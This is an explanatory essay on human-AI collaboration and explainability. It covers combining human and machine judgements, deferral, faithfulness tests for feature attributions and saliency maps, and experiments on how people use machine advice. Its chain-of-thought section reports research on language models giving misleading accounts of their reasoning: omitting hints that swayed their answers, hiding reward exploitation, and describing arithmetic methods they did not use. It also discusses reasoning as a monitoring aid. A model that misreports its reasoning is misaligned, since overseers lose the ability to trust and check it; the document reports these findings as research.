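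The assumption about agreement doesn't hold exactly in these data. Clinicians sometimes rejected an answer that they and the machine had both given, which on a yes-or-no question can turn two wrong answers into a right one. Accounting for this means adding N₀₀₁ − N₁₁₀ to both differences. In the colorectal study, clinicians corrected a shared wrong answer in 245 cases and abandoned a shared right answer in 173, so the team's lead over the machine grows from 703 cases to 775. In the colitis study, the correction accounts for 37 of the 70 cases by which the team beat the clinicians alone. Some of that gain may have come from looking at the video twice, which a comparison group that took a second look without AI advice could have tested.

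There are other reasons to treat the seven studies as illustrations. Five used a simulated AI rather than a real product, and Campagner and colleagues say the analysis is "not designed as a controlled experimental validation". Some totals also don't match the study descriptions. Twelve radiologists judging 120 knee lesions should give 1,440 decisions, but the counts add up to 1,548. Seven orthopaedists looking at 12 X-ray images each should give 84, but the counts add up to 288. The codes also don't separate missed disease from false alarms, so a team with more wrong overrides than right ones could still have done patients more good.

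These counts, like any measure of synergy, come too late to help a radiologist decide a case on which she and the machine disagree. She needs some way to tell in advance which of them is likely to be right.

### Why two calibrated probabilities are not enough

*A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) proves that no rule for combining calibrated probabilities from a person and a machine is safe in every setting. A hospital therefore can't assume that it is safe to average the radiologist's and the machine's probabilities, or to go with whichever of the two is more confident.

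A collaboration strategy here is a fixed rule that takes each party's probability for a case and returns yes or no. A strategy is *reliable* if, in every possible setting where the parties are calibrated, it is at least as accurate as the least accurate of them. This is a low bar, since the team doesn't have to match its most accurate member. A strategy is *non-collaborative* if it always follows the same party's answer, except possibly when another party gives a probability of exactly 0 or 1. It may also settle the chosen party's 50–50 cases either way, which makes no difference to accuracy. The theorem is that every reliable strategy is non-collaborative.

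For example, suppose two hospitals have 200 patients each. In both, the doctor and the machine each estimate every patient's chance of being ill as either 90% or 30%.

| Doctor | Machine | Patients | Ill in hospital A | Ill in hospital B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 90 | 90 | 80 |
| 90% | 30% | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 30% | 90% | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 30% | 30% | 90 | 30 | 20 |

The doctor and the machine are both perfectly calibrated in both hospitals. Of the 100 patients the doctor gives a 90% chance of being ill, 90 are ill, and of the 100 she gives a 30% chance, 30 are ill. The same is true of the machine. Each alone is right for 160 of the 200 patients, or 80%.

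When they disagree, the party who says 90% is more confident than the one who says 30%, so following the more confident party means answering "ill". Averaging the two numbers gives 60%, which leads to the same answer. This raises accuracy to 85% in hospital B. In hospital A, it lowers accuracy to 75%, which is worse than either party alone, because every patient they disagree about is healthy. Answering "healthy" whenever they disagree gives 85% in A and 75% in B. No one can tell from the probabilities which hospital this is, and following the same party every time is the only policy that guarantees 80% in both.

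Calibration covers all the cases to which the doctor gives 90%, so it doesn't determine how often she is right in the small part of them where the machine disagrees. Peng and colleagues prove the general theorem by showing that, for any strategy that sometimes goes against each party, they can build a setting in which those departures turn out badly.

The exception is when a calibrated party gives a probability of 1, because the event then happens in all such cases, including those where the other party disagrees. Even a probability of 95% gives no such guarantee. Peng and colleagues suggest giving one party the decision and letting the other overrule only obvious errors, which is how a sensible person would treat the broken leg. But the guarantee holds only if certainty is never mistaken, and a clinician who feels certain may be wrong, so Meehl's count of successful exceptions is still necessary.

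The theorem rules out a guarantee that collaboration will succeed for a hospital that knows only the two numbers, but it doesn't show that collaboration usually fails. The strategies it covers receive a separate probability for every case, so Campagner and colleagues understate the result when they describe it as being about strategies that use only each party's overall accuracy.

Peng and colleagues identify two kinds of extra knowledge that make collaboration work. The first is that the parties err independently. Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785 shows that jurors who err independently, and are each more likely right than wrong, do better by majority vote. If three such jurors are each right 70% of the time, their majority is right 78.4% of the time. Nobody can assume independence when a doctor and a machine look at the same blurred scan. The second is knowledge of how often each combination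 of predictions and outcome occurs, which people can learn from records. In the example, a hospital that followed up the 20 disputed patients would soon know whether it was A or B.

### Learning to defer

Engineers can use such records to decide whether the person or the machine should answer a case. In learning to defer, a method that Madras and colleagues proposed in 2018, the system answers some cases and passes on those where the person is likely to do better. If only accuracy matters, it should pass on a case when the person is more likely than the machine to be right. If the person's time is expensive, the difference in probability has to be large enough to justify the expense.

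The system's confidence is therefore not enough to decide which cases should go to a person. A system that is 60% confident about a scan should keep it if radiologists get such scans right only half the time. But if radiologists are right 97% of the time, the system should pass the scan on even when it is 90% confident. Estimating a person's accuracy requires past cases that include both the person's answer and the correct one. Enough of those cases must come from that person or similar people, because a radiologist and a trainee will find different scans difficult.

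Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested a simple version at Google DeepMind. The task was to decide whether each of 1,918 sentences written by the language model Gemini was factually accurate. Another AI model researched each sentence 50 times with a search engine. The researchers took its most common verdict as its answer and the share of usable runs that gave that verdict as its confidence. Several people recruited online also checked each sentence, and the researchers used their majority verdict.

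The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences and the human majority on 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, the people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI only 60.5%. Giving those 280 to the people and leaving the rest to the AI raised accuracy to 89.3%. The people's 10.8-point advantage on those sentences added about 30 correct answers, or 1.6% of the total.

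The deferral rule looked only at the AI's confidence, but Jain and colleagues chose its 62% cut-off after seeing how accurate both the humans and the AI were at each level of confidence. Deferring helped because human accuracy fell less steeply than the AI's on the harder sentences. If those sentences had been equally hard for people, deferring them would have gained nothing. Because the researchers chose the cut-off on the same sentences they used to measure the gain, the 89.3% figure may be slightly too high, though a range of other cut-offs also beat the AI alone.

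They then tested whether the AI could help people with the sentences it had passed on to them. It could, if its verdict was hidden. People who saw only its search results and quotations from its sources did better than unaided people when the AI's verdict was right (79.3% against 71.3%), and no worse when it was wrong. When people also saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts, they did better still where it was right but significantly worse where it was wrong. When these sentences were decided by a majority vote of people who had seen only the evidence, the combined system reached 91.3%.

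In a later round, after more practice, individual people working without help had improved from 75.1% to 82.7% on the full set. The evidence no longer made a significant difference on the deferred sentences, and showing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence now lowered accuracy. Deferral still helped, with the unaided majority and the AI together reaching 90.3%. A system learns when to defer from how particular people perform at a particular time, so its estimates go out of date when those people gain experience, just as a user's record of a system goes out of date after an update. People could also get worse, for instance if the system handles all the easy cases and new staff never practise on them.

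Deferral would not help with Professor Glotz either. The table gives a 90% probability that he will go to the cinema, and because it contains no information about his leg, it provides no basis for marking this Friday as doubtful and passing it to a person. A deferral rule trained on the same data would also miss the case. A system can hand over cases that look difficult from its data, but when the decisive fact is missing from those data, a person can catch the error only by checking the cases that the system would have kept.

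## Tests of whether explanations are true to the model

Feature attribution methods give each input, or feature, a number meant to show how much it affected a particular output. Accurate numbers would give a doctor using a neural network's prediction a better chance of noticing that the network had ignored something important. Researchers can test whether the numbers are faithful to the model, and several widely used methods have done badly on such tests.

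### Dividing a prediction among its inputs

Game theorists use the Shapley value to divide a team's winnings among its players according to what each contributed. A popular program called SHAP applies the same formula to a model, treating the model's features as the players and its output as the winnings.

Imagine that Lucie's bank has a model that estimates the probability that she will default on a loan. It uses two facts, that she has made late payments (A) and that she has large debts (B). It outputs 0.1 with neither fact, 0.3 with A alone, 0.2 with B alone and 0.6 with both. If the model receives A first, A adds 0.2 and B then adds 0.3. If it receives B first, B adds 0.1 and A then adds 0.4. The Shapley value is the average over the two orders:

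A: (0.2 + 0.4) / 2 = 0.3

B: (0.3 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.2

The shares add up to 0.5, the difference between the output with both facts and the output with neither. With more features, the average covers every possible order, and the software usually has to estimate it.

The formula is attractive because it is the only way to divide the total that meets a few reasonable conditions. For example, a feature that never changes the output gets nothing, and two features that always contribute equally get equal shares. But Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) show in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* that the numbers also depend on choices Lucie would never see. Most models can't run with a blank where the debts should be, so the software fills the gap with values from other customers. It can pick those customers at random, or pick only those who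 match Lucie on the facts it is keeping.

Picking values at random creates people who could not exist, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years in the same job. The training data included nobody like that, so the model's output for such a person may be arbitrary, but that output still affects the explanation. Kumar and colleagues describe how other researchers exploited this in 2020. They built models that discriminated illegally against real people but behaved differently on the artificial ones, so that SHAP's explanations made the models look fair.

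Picking similar customers avoids the impossible people, but makes the shares depend on how the analyst lists the features. Suppose the bank's file gives Lucie's debts in euros (C) as well as in pounds (B). C adds no information, and the model's output for every customer stays the same. Averaging over the six possible orders now gives A a share of 0.33, and B and C about 0.08 each. Recording debt twice has reduced its total share from 0.20 to 0.17. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) notes that the faithfulness of Shapley explanations also varies significantly with the definition an analyst chooses.

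### What the numbers do not mean

SHAP measures how much each feature contributes to a model's prediction, which can differ from the feature's effect in the world. Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues warn users about this in *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, an article in SHAP's own documentation. They simulated a company that sells subscriptions, so they knew the true effect of every feature, and trained a model to predict which customers would renew. SHAP showed that reporting more bugs raised the predicted chance of renewal. In the simulation, reporting a bug has no effect on renewal, and running into one makes renewal slightly less likely. But customers who need the product use it more, so they encounter and report more bugs, and they also renew more often.

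The model is still useful for forecasting revenue. But a manager who took the attributions as advice would add bugs to the product and stop giving discounts. Discounts help a little in the simulation, but the sales staff give the largest ones to customers they expect to lose, so the model associates discounts with leaving. In both cases the attributions could be perfectly faithful to the model, but it would be a mistake to read them as facts about customers.

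Shapley shares also don't show what the model would predict if one of the facts about Lucie changed. The share of A is 0.3, but removing A while keeping B lowers the output by 0.4, from 0.6 to 0.2. The problem is clearer in a model that uses only income. Lucie's attribution is then the output for her income minus the average output for all customers. A positive attribution means that her predicted risk is above average, but she can't infer from it that earning slightly more would lower that risk, because predicted risk might rise a little just above her income before it falls.

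Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, turned this into a general result. It covers methods that are complete, which means that the shares add up to the output minus its average, and linear, which means roughly that if a model just adds up separate effects, each feature gets the share it would have had alone. SHAP has both properties, and so does another common method, Integrated Gradients. Suppose someone uses such an attribution to decide whether raising a feature raises the output. Let sensitivity be the probability of answering yes when that is correct, and specificity the probability of answering no when that is correct, each for the least favourable model. Then, however the person reads the attribution,

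specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Tossing a coin and ignoring the attribution achieves 0.5 for each, so no reading of the attribution can be guaranteed to do better than chance. The proof works because these methods compare Lucie's case with cases far from hers. A mathematician can therefore construct a model with any given attribution and any given behaviour near her case by adjusting how the model behaves on distant cases.

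A theorem about the least favourable model might not matter much for the models people train. For example, the attributions do give the right direction for a linear model, where each feature has a constant effect. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also trained neural networks on eight standard datasets, moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range, and recorded the change in output. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing, both about the direction of the change and about whether the output was sensitive to the feature. Simpler methods that use only the model's behaviour near the case sometimes did better on tables of data, but no method did much better than guessing on images.

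They advise deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model repeatedly with altered inputs. Lucie's bank, for example, could remove the late payments from her file. In the experiments, 20 altered copies of a case were enough to find the right answer that the attributions were supposed to match.

Attributions inside language models show a similar weakness. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) applied SHAP to 116 features that a separate tool had extracted from a language model's internal activity, then altered those features to see what each one did. The attributions correlated modestly (0.25 to 0.28) with how much a feature mattered. They did not correlate significantly with the direction in which it pushed the output, although the weights of a simple linear classifier did (0.41).

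### Tests on broken networks

For images, an attribution is usually a saliency map, which colours the pixels that the method rates as important. People at first judged these maps largely by eye, but a viewer can't tell this way whether a map shows what the network used. If a network labels a photograph "dog" and the map highlights the dog, the map looks right because the viewer already knows where the dog is.

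In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo and colleagues (2018) replaced this judgement with experiments. In one, they shuffled the labels of the training images, so that a handwritten 0 might be labelled 7, and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. This network could only guess about new images. They compared its maps with those from a properly trained network for the same images. In another experiment, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, one layer after another, starting at the output. A method that describes the network should produce very different maps after changes this large.

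*Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) reports that only two of the methods fully passed. The others produced similar-looking maps whether or not the network had learned anything. For example, the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes that Guided Backpropagation's maps stayed much the same even after every layer was randomized. A map that traces the outline of a dog will look convincing whatever the network does, because the outline is already in the photograph.

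These experiments can reveal that a method is bad, but passing them doesn't prove that it is good. For example, a program that used the weights to draw meaningless patterns would pass the second experiment because the patterns would change whenever the weights did.

Researchers have since found the same problem in methods that look inside the network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Standard analysis found spots in its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it tested many spots without allowing for chance. The paper reports a comparable result for a language model with random weights. A simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity as it processed 300 sentences from film reviews could predict to some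 extent whether a sentence was positive. The model had not been trained to represent sentiment, but its activity carried enough information about the words for the classifier to learn the difference itself.

The paper recommends also running every method on a randomised copy of the network, and counting only what the method finds in the trained network beyond what it finds in the copy. This takes little effort and would remove many false findings. It doesn't help when several incompatible explanations fit the trained network equally well, which the paper considers the deeper problem. Large networks often contain spare routes to the same output. If a researcher switches off one route and another takes over, the output doesn't change, and she may wrongly conclude that the first route played no part.

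### Explanations that disagree

Different methods often give different explanations of the same prediction. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), 84% of the data scientists interviewed had encountered such disagreements in their daily work. Measuring the faithfulness of each explanation may not settle them, since common measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders, as Shanklin, Němeček and Biega prove in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026).

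One such measure, sufficiency, is how close the output stays to the original when the model receives only the features named in the explanation. Another, comprehensiveness, is how far the output falls when those features are deleted. Say the bank's model uses Lucie's stated salary, her tax return (which shows the same salary) and her late payments. It outputs a risk of 0.6 with all three, 0.5 with the salary alone and 0.2 with the late payments alone. "Low salary" is the more faithful explanation by sufficiency, because the salary alone gives an output closer to 0.6. But "late payments" is more faithful by comprehensiveness, because deleting the late payments lowers the output to 0.5, while deleting the salary changes nothing, since the tax return still contains it.

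Infidelity measures how far attributions are from predicting what happens when someone alters the inputs, using the average squared error. The result depends on which alterations the tester tries. In the earlier example with A and B, the Shapley shares of 0.3 and 0.2 are each off by 0.1 for the removal of a single fact, but their sum is exactly right for the removal of both. Shares of 0.4 and 0.3 are exactly right for each single removal, but their sum is off by 0.2 for the removal of both. The second pair therefore scores better if the tester tries only single removals, while the Shapley shares score better if all three removals have equal weight, with an average squared error of about 0.007 against 0.013.

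Shanklin and colleagues conclude that requiring an explanation to be "faithful" is incomplete until people say what the explanation is supposed to claim about the model. They apply this to the notices American lenders must send when they refuse credit, which have to list the "principal reasons" for the decision. One US bank has proposed choosing those reasons by a form of Shapley value. Shanklin and colleagues find that the law and the purpose of the notices justify some of the choices built into that procedure but leave others open. Their conclusion seems right for Lucie too. If she wants to know which single entry in her file made the difference, the relevant test is to delete entries one at a time, and the salary fails it.

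Even if a bank settles on one measure, its explanations may still be unstable. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, a preprint by independent researchers, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) found that retraining a model on the same data with a different random starting point produced unstable rankings of features by importance in 68% of 77 public datasets. This happens when features are correlated, as income and the ratio of debt to income are, because the model can rely on either. They argue that no method can avoid this, because if two equally good models rank two such features in opposite orders, a single ranking can't be faithful to both. An analyst can report each model's own ranking and accept that it may flip after retraining, or average over many models and report a tie.

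The theorem is less damaging than its title suggests. Lucie needs to know why the bank's model refused her, and an average over 25 models the bank might have used instead doesn't explain that model's decision. But if retraining the model could have put debt first, that instability is a good reason not to read "your income was the main factor" as a finding about her finances.

### Models simple enough to read

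By 2026 some researchers wanted to give up explaining black boxes to users altogether. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) call the project paradoxical in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, a position paper with dozens of signatories from universities and companies. They argue that a completely faithful and exhaustive explanation would be as complicated as the model, while one simple enough for a user can't adequately represent what the model computes.

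This argument shows that a readable explanation must be incomplete, but not that it must be false. For example, "late payments raised your predicted risk" can be true of a model even if it leaves out much of what the model does. The tests give stronger evidence that many explanations are false.

In the 2019 version of her case for readable models, Rudin argued that an explanation that matches a black box in 90% of cases is wrong about the other 10%, and the user doesn't know which cases those are. She also objected that a saliency map shows which parts of an image a network used but not how it used them. In her example, a photograph of a dog had nearly identical maps for the labels "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute".

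Rudin argues that black boxes are often unnecessary. On data from Florida, a short list of rules predicted new arrests about as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three previous offences. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. A defendant can work out his own prediction, notice if the court has his age wrong, and object to being judged by his age at all. Rudin expects simple, accurate models to exist for many problems, because when many different models are about equally accurate on the data, some of them are likely to be simple.

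The usual objection is that readable models work for tables, where each column means something to a person, but not for images or language. No readable rule about the brightness of a single pixel will find a tumour. For images, Rudin proposes networks that work in steps people can follow, such as comparing part of a photograph with part of a stored example. AsymMirai, which compares the left breast with the right, does this successfully, though it is only partly readable. The objection is much stronger for language, because nobody has built a readable model that can do what a chatbot does. A bank that scores loan applications can therefore take Rudin's advice, and ought to have a good reason if it doesn't, but a doctor who asks a language model a question in plain English has no readable alternative.

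### The reasons a language model gives

Unlike other networks, many language models write out a chain of thought, a passage of step-by-step reasoning, before they answer. If that reasoning produces the answer, a user can check it as they would a colleague's. Researchers have tested whether it does in two main ways, by interfering with the reasoning and by adding something to the question that ought to appear in the reasoning.

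In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) altered a model's written reasoning, for example by inserting a mistake, and then let the model finish. If the answer stays the same, it probably didn't depend on the reasoning. Models relied heavily on their written reasoning for some tasks and largely ignored it for others. On most tasks, larger models produced less faithful reasoning than smaller ones.

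Those models are now old, and developers have since trained "reasoning models" to work through problems at length. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) found that these were much more reliable than earlier models at describing how a cue in the question had influenced them.

Even the more reliable explanations often left out what had changed a model's answer. For the 2025 paper *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 39%, as Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me*. When further training taught a model to exploit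 hints for reward, it mentioned doing so in less than 2% of cases.

Young repeated the experiment with 12 models whose weights are public. He put 498 questions to each model, first without a hint and then with six kinds of hint, all pointing to the same wrong answer. One hint cited a Stanford professor, another referred to an answer the model had supposedly given before, and another was presented as coming from a stolen answer key. He counted a hint as influential if the model switched to the hinted answer, which happened 10,276 times with the five kinds of hint that used words. He then used another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, to judge whether the reasoning had acknowledged the hint.

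Models acknowledged the influence in 69.7% of those cases. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% and were not strongly related to model size. Models acknowledged the stolen answer key 79.4% of the time, the professor's opinion 53.9% and their own supposed earlier answer only 35.5%. So they least often acknowledged the influences that a user is most likely to introduce by accident, such as an expert's opinion.

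The exact rates deserve little weight. Young also used a second procedure, which first searched the reasoning for words suggesting an acknowledgement and sent only the unclear cases to a panel of AI judges. It gave an overall rate of 82.6% and a rate of 97.3% for the professor hint, compared with 53.9% for that hint under the first procedure. A model can easily mention the professor and then defend the answer on other grounds, which one procedure counts as an acknowledgement and the other may not. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints 74.8% of the time in Young's tests and 39% in Anthropic's, perhaps because Young's hints were more explicit. Some models may also have switched answers for reasons unrelated to the hint, in which case they had nothing to acknowledge. The tests still show that models quite often leave out something that changed their answer, but nobody can yet measure the rate dependably.

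Someone who reads only a model's final answer will usually not learn about the hint. A keyword search found the hint in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93% of its reasoning and never in an answer. Young calls this suppression, but an answer is shorter than the reasoning and would leave out many things anyway.

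Models also give unfaithful reasoning when nobody has planted a hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports that models sometimes give the same answer to two opposite questions and justify it with a different argument each time. If a model answers yes when asked whether one river is longer than another, and yes again when asked whether it is shorter, it can't have derived both answers from the facts in its arguments. Reasoning models did this less often, but still did it.

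Another Anthropic study from 2025 examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the rough size of the sum while another computed the last digit, and together they produced 95. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the method taught at school, adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. It had presumably learned that description from people's explanations of arithmetic, and had learned its actual method separately. The researchers traced the calculation in a simplified substitute for the network, so their own account could also be wrong. If it is right, the model explained its correct answer with a sensible method that it had not used.

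Some researchers argue that written reasoning helps people monitor a model even though it isn't fully faithful, and the hint experiments support a limited version of this claim. A user learns something important if the reasoning mentions a stolen answer key, but much less if it mentions nothing suspicious.

### Checking the answer instead

A user who wants to know whether an answer is right may not need to know how the model produced it. In a 2023 paper, Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld argued that an explanation helps someone decide well only to the extent that it lets her verify the answer. Suppose a tenant asks a language model whether she may keep a cat, and gets the answer yes with a quotation from clause 14 of her lease. She can read the clause, and if it permits cats, the answer is right, even if it was a guess that didn't depend on the clause. The quotation has to match the lease, but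 it doesn't have to reflect how the model reached its answer. Similarly, people in the Google DeepMind experiment on checking sentences did well with quotations from the AI's sources even when they couldn't see its verdict.

Mathematics allows the strictest checks. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051 takes some work, but anyone given 83 and 97 can confirm them with one multiplication. Similarly, if a person or an AI system writes a proof in a formal language such as Lean, a small program can check that every step follows from the ones before, so nobody has to trust the author or know how the author found the proof.

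Caraker and colleagues formalized their results about attributions in Lean, a program that checks proofs. The formalization has 305 theorems and lemmas resting on 16 assumptions, and it led them to two logical inconsistencies that they had missed when checking by hand. But Lean doesn't check whether the assumptions hold for real models, or whether the English text around the proofs is correct. That text wrongly states that Bilodeau and colleagues proved that completeness and linearity cannot coexist. SHAP has both properties, and the theorem is about what people can't learn from methods that have them.

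Most predictions are less certain than a proof but better supported than a guess. A biopsy can confirm what a network found on a scan, though it puts the patient through an invasive procedure, and a laboratory can test whether a proposed molecule binds to its target. Checking is worthwhile when it is much easier than finding the answer and the result arrives before the decision.

When a system forecasts that a defendant will offend again, the judge can't check the forecast against any document or test on the day of the hearing, because the event lies in the future and may depend on what she decides. She can confirm that the file records his age and previous convictions correctly and, if the forecast comes from a short list of rules, that the court applied the rules correctly. Afroogh and colleagues also recommend verification, but they mean that experts should test a system's predictions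 against known outcomes, which for a forecast like this one means a record of what happened to other people.

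## Experiments on how people use machine advice

A judge who cannot check a forecast of reoffending still has to decide how far to let it change her mind. Psychologists study such decisions by asking people to make a judgement alone, showing them a machine's advice, and then asking them to judge again. Each person's first answer shows whether they would have agreed with the machine anyway.

### Measuring how far advice moves people

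When the answer is a number, researchers can calculate the weight a person gives the advice:

weight on advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer).

*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) measured how far people moved towards advice in an experiment where 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph. If someone guesses 143 pounds, sees advice of 163 and changes her answer to 152, she has moved 9 of the 20 pounds towards the advice, so the weight of advice is 0.45. It would be 0 if she had ignored the advice and 1 if she had adopted it. If her first guess had matched the advice, the formula would divide by zero, and researchers would learn nothing about her reliance.

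When advice comes from one random person, the best policy is generally to average it with one's own guess, giving the advice a weight of 0.5. People usually move only 30% to 35% of the way toward it. Because they discount each other's advice too, a low weight on a machine's advice is weak evidence that people distrust machines.

For yes-or-no questions, the informative cases are those where the person and the machine initially disagree. *Raising the Stakes* (Johnson, 2026) reports how often people adopt the machine's answer when they were wrong and it was right, and how often they keep their own answer when they were right and it was wrong. In the notation of Campagner and colleagues, these rates are N₀₁₁ / (N₀₁₁ + N₀₁₀) and N₁₀₁ / (N₁₀₁ + N₁₀₀). Neither rate means much alone, because someone who always follows the machine gets 1 on the first and 0 on the second, and someone who never follows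 it gets the reverse.

Asking people for a first answer can change how they treat the advice. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, cite an earlier experiment in which people who answered first were less likely to agree with an AI system than people who saw its recommendation immediately. A radiologist who sees the software's mark together with the images does not commit to her own opinion first, so experiments that ask for a first answer may underestimate how often she would follow the software.

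Most participants in these experiments are novices. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 tested novices, and seven used a simulated AI. Such experiments can show which of two displays works better, but they are poor evidence of how often a specialist will follow bad advice at work.

### Aversion, appreciation and automation bias

The best-known finding in this field is that people give up on a good algorithm after watching it make mistakes. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked people to predict from application files how well business students had done. Some participants first watched a statistical model make 15 predictions and saw the true results, some made 15 predictions themselves, some did both, and the rest did neither. All participants then bet on either their own predictions or the model's, and earned $1 for each of ten predictions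 that came within five percentiles of the truth.

The model's predictions were off by about 23 percentiles on average and people's by about 27. Betting on the model would have earned $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for betting on people's predictions. But people who had watched the model perform were less likely to bet on it than people who hadn't. The same thing happened when the alternative was another participant's predictions, and when the task was to rank American states by number of airline passengers, where the model's errors were about half as large as people's.

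Across the five studies, 741 people saw both the model's predictions and a person's, and the model outperformed the person for 610 of them. Even those 610 were less likely to choose the model than people who had never seen it perform, though the difference was not significant in one of the four studies that made this comparison. Lower confidence in the model may explain this. In the first study, confidence in the model averaged 3.04 on a scale from 1 to 5 among people who had seen neither forecaster perform, and 2.49 among those who had seen only the model. Seeing their own larger errors did not significantly lower people's confidence in themselves.

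Four years later, Logg and colleagues reported the opposite preference. In one experiment, people estimated a man's weight from a photograph. They all received the same advice, 163 pounds, which was the average of 415 earlier guesses and one pound below his true weight. Some were told that the advice came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. Both descriptions were true, because averaging is a simple algorithm. On average, people gave the advice a weight of 0.45 when they thought it came from an algorithm and 0.30 when they thought it came from people. The corresponding weights were 0.37 and 0.21 when people forecast the chart positions of songs, and 0.38 and 0.26 when they predicted how much someone would like a possible date. Logg and colleagues also asked 119 researchers to predict the dating result. On average, the researchers expected people to give less weight to advice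 from the algorithm than to advice from people.

The two papers' findings conflict less than their titles do. Logg and colleagues point out that people in the 2015 experiments who had not seen the model perform chose it more often than their own judgement. Nobody in the photograph experiment learned how accurate the algorithm was. People seem to start with high expectations of a machine and lower them sharply when they see it make a mistake.

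People's willingness to rely on an algorithm also depends on what they compare it with. Logg and colleagues mostly compared it with other people's advice, whereas most of the earlier experiments compared it with the participant's own judgement, which people tend to overrate. The preference for algorithms weakened when Logg and colleagues let people choose between an algorithm's estimate and their own. It also weakened among national security professionals who make forecasts regularly, which made their forecasts less accurate.

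Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly. An organisation could get staff to accept a good model by letting them adjust its forecasts, though their changes may make the forecasts less accurate.

Automation bias looks like the reverse of aversion. In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, students flew a simulated aircraft and watched its gauges. Some had an automated aid that usually alerted them to problems. Students with the aid missed about 41% of the problems it failed to report, while students without an aid missed about 3%. When the aid gave a wrong instruction that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time.

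Experience only partly protects people from following wrong advice. In a 2023 study by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside a suggested category of suspicion, presented as an AI system's. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience chose the correct category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced chose correctly about 20% of the time and the most experienced about 45%.

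Feedback may explain why people abandon a machine in one experiment and follow it without question in another. The forecasters in the 2015 experiments saw the true result after every prediction. A pilot whose aid fails to warn her of a problem has nothing else to alert her to it, and the radiologists did not learn which suggestions were wrong. Most users of opaque systems also lack prompt feedback. A doctor, for example, may not find out for years that a low risk score was misleading. This explanation fits the results, but it remains a guess because the experiments differ in many other ways.

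### Clinicians with a biased model

If people follow wrong advice because they don't notice the error, an explanation might help them see it. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested this in a 2023 JAMA study. They showed 457 American clinicians descriptions of hospital patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and asked how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause.

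The clinicians saw predictions from an ordinary AI model for some patients and predictions that the researchers had deliberately biased for others, for instance towards pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. A randomly chosen group also received explanations, which were coloured maps of the X-ray regions that had influenced the model.

Without AI, the clinicians' diagnoses were right 73.0% of the time. The ordinary model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 with explanations. The biased predictions lowered it by 11.3 points, or by 9.1 with explanations. The explanations were maps, and those for the biased predictions could highlight regions with no bearing on the diagnosis. An attentive clinician could therefore have caught the fault, but few seem to have done so. Clinicians given biased predictions were about two points more accurate with the maps than without them, but the difference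 was not significant (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2 points).

The biased predictions lowered accuracy far more than the ordinary ones raised it. If clinicians always responded this way, a mixture of the two would lower overall accuracy once more than about 20% of the predictions were biased, or about 33% if the predictions came with explanations. However, the clinicians were responding to case descriptions in a survey, and might be more careful with patients they were treating.

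### Results from 106 experiments

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. The experiments measured different things, such as accuracy and quality, so the researchers converted every result to Hedges' g. This is the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation, with a small correction for sample size.

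People with AI did better than people alone, a result called augmentation (g = 0.64, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74). But they did worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07), so on average there was no synergy. If scores follow a bell curve, an average person with AI would beat about 74% of unaided people but only about 41% of scores from the better of the two alone. The second comparison is slightly biased against the teams, because the higher of two measured scores tends to be inflated by chance.

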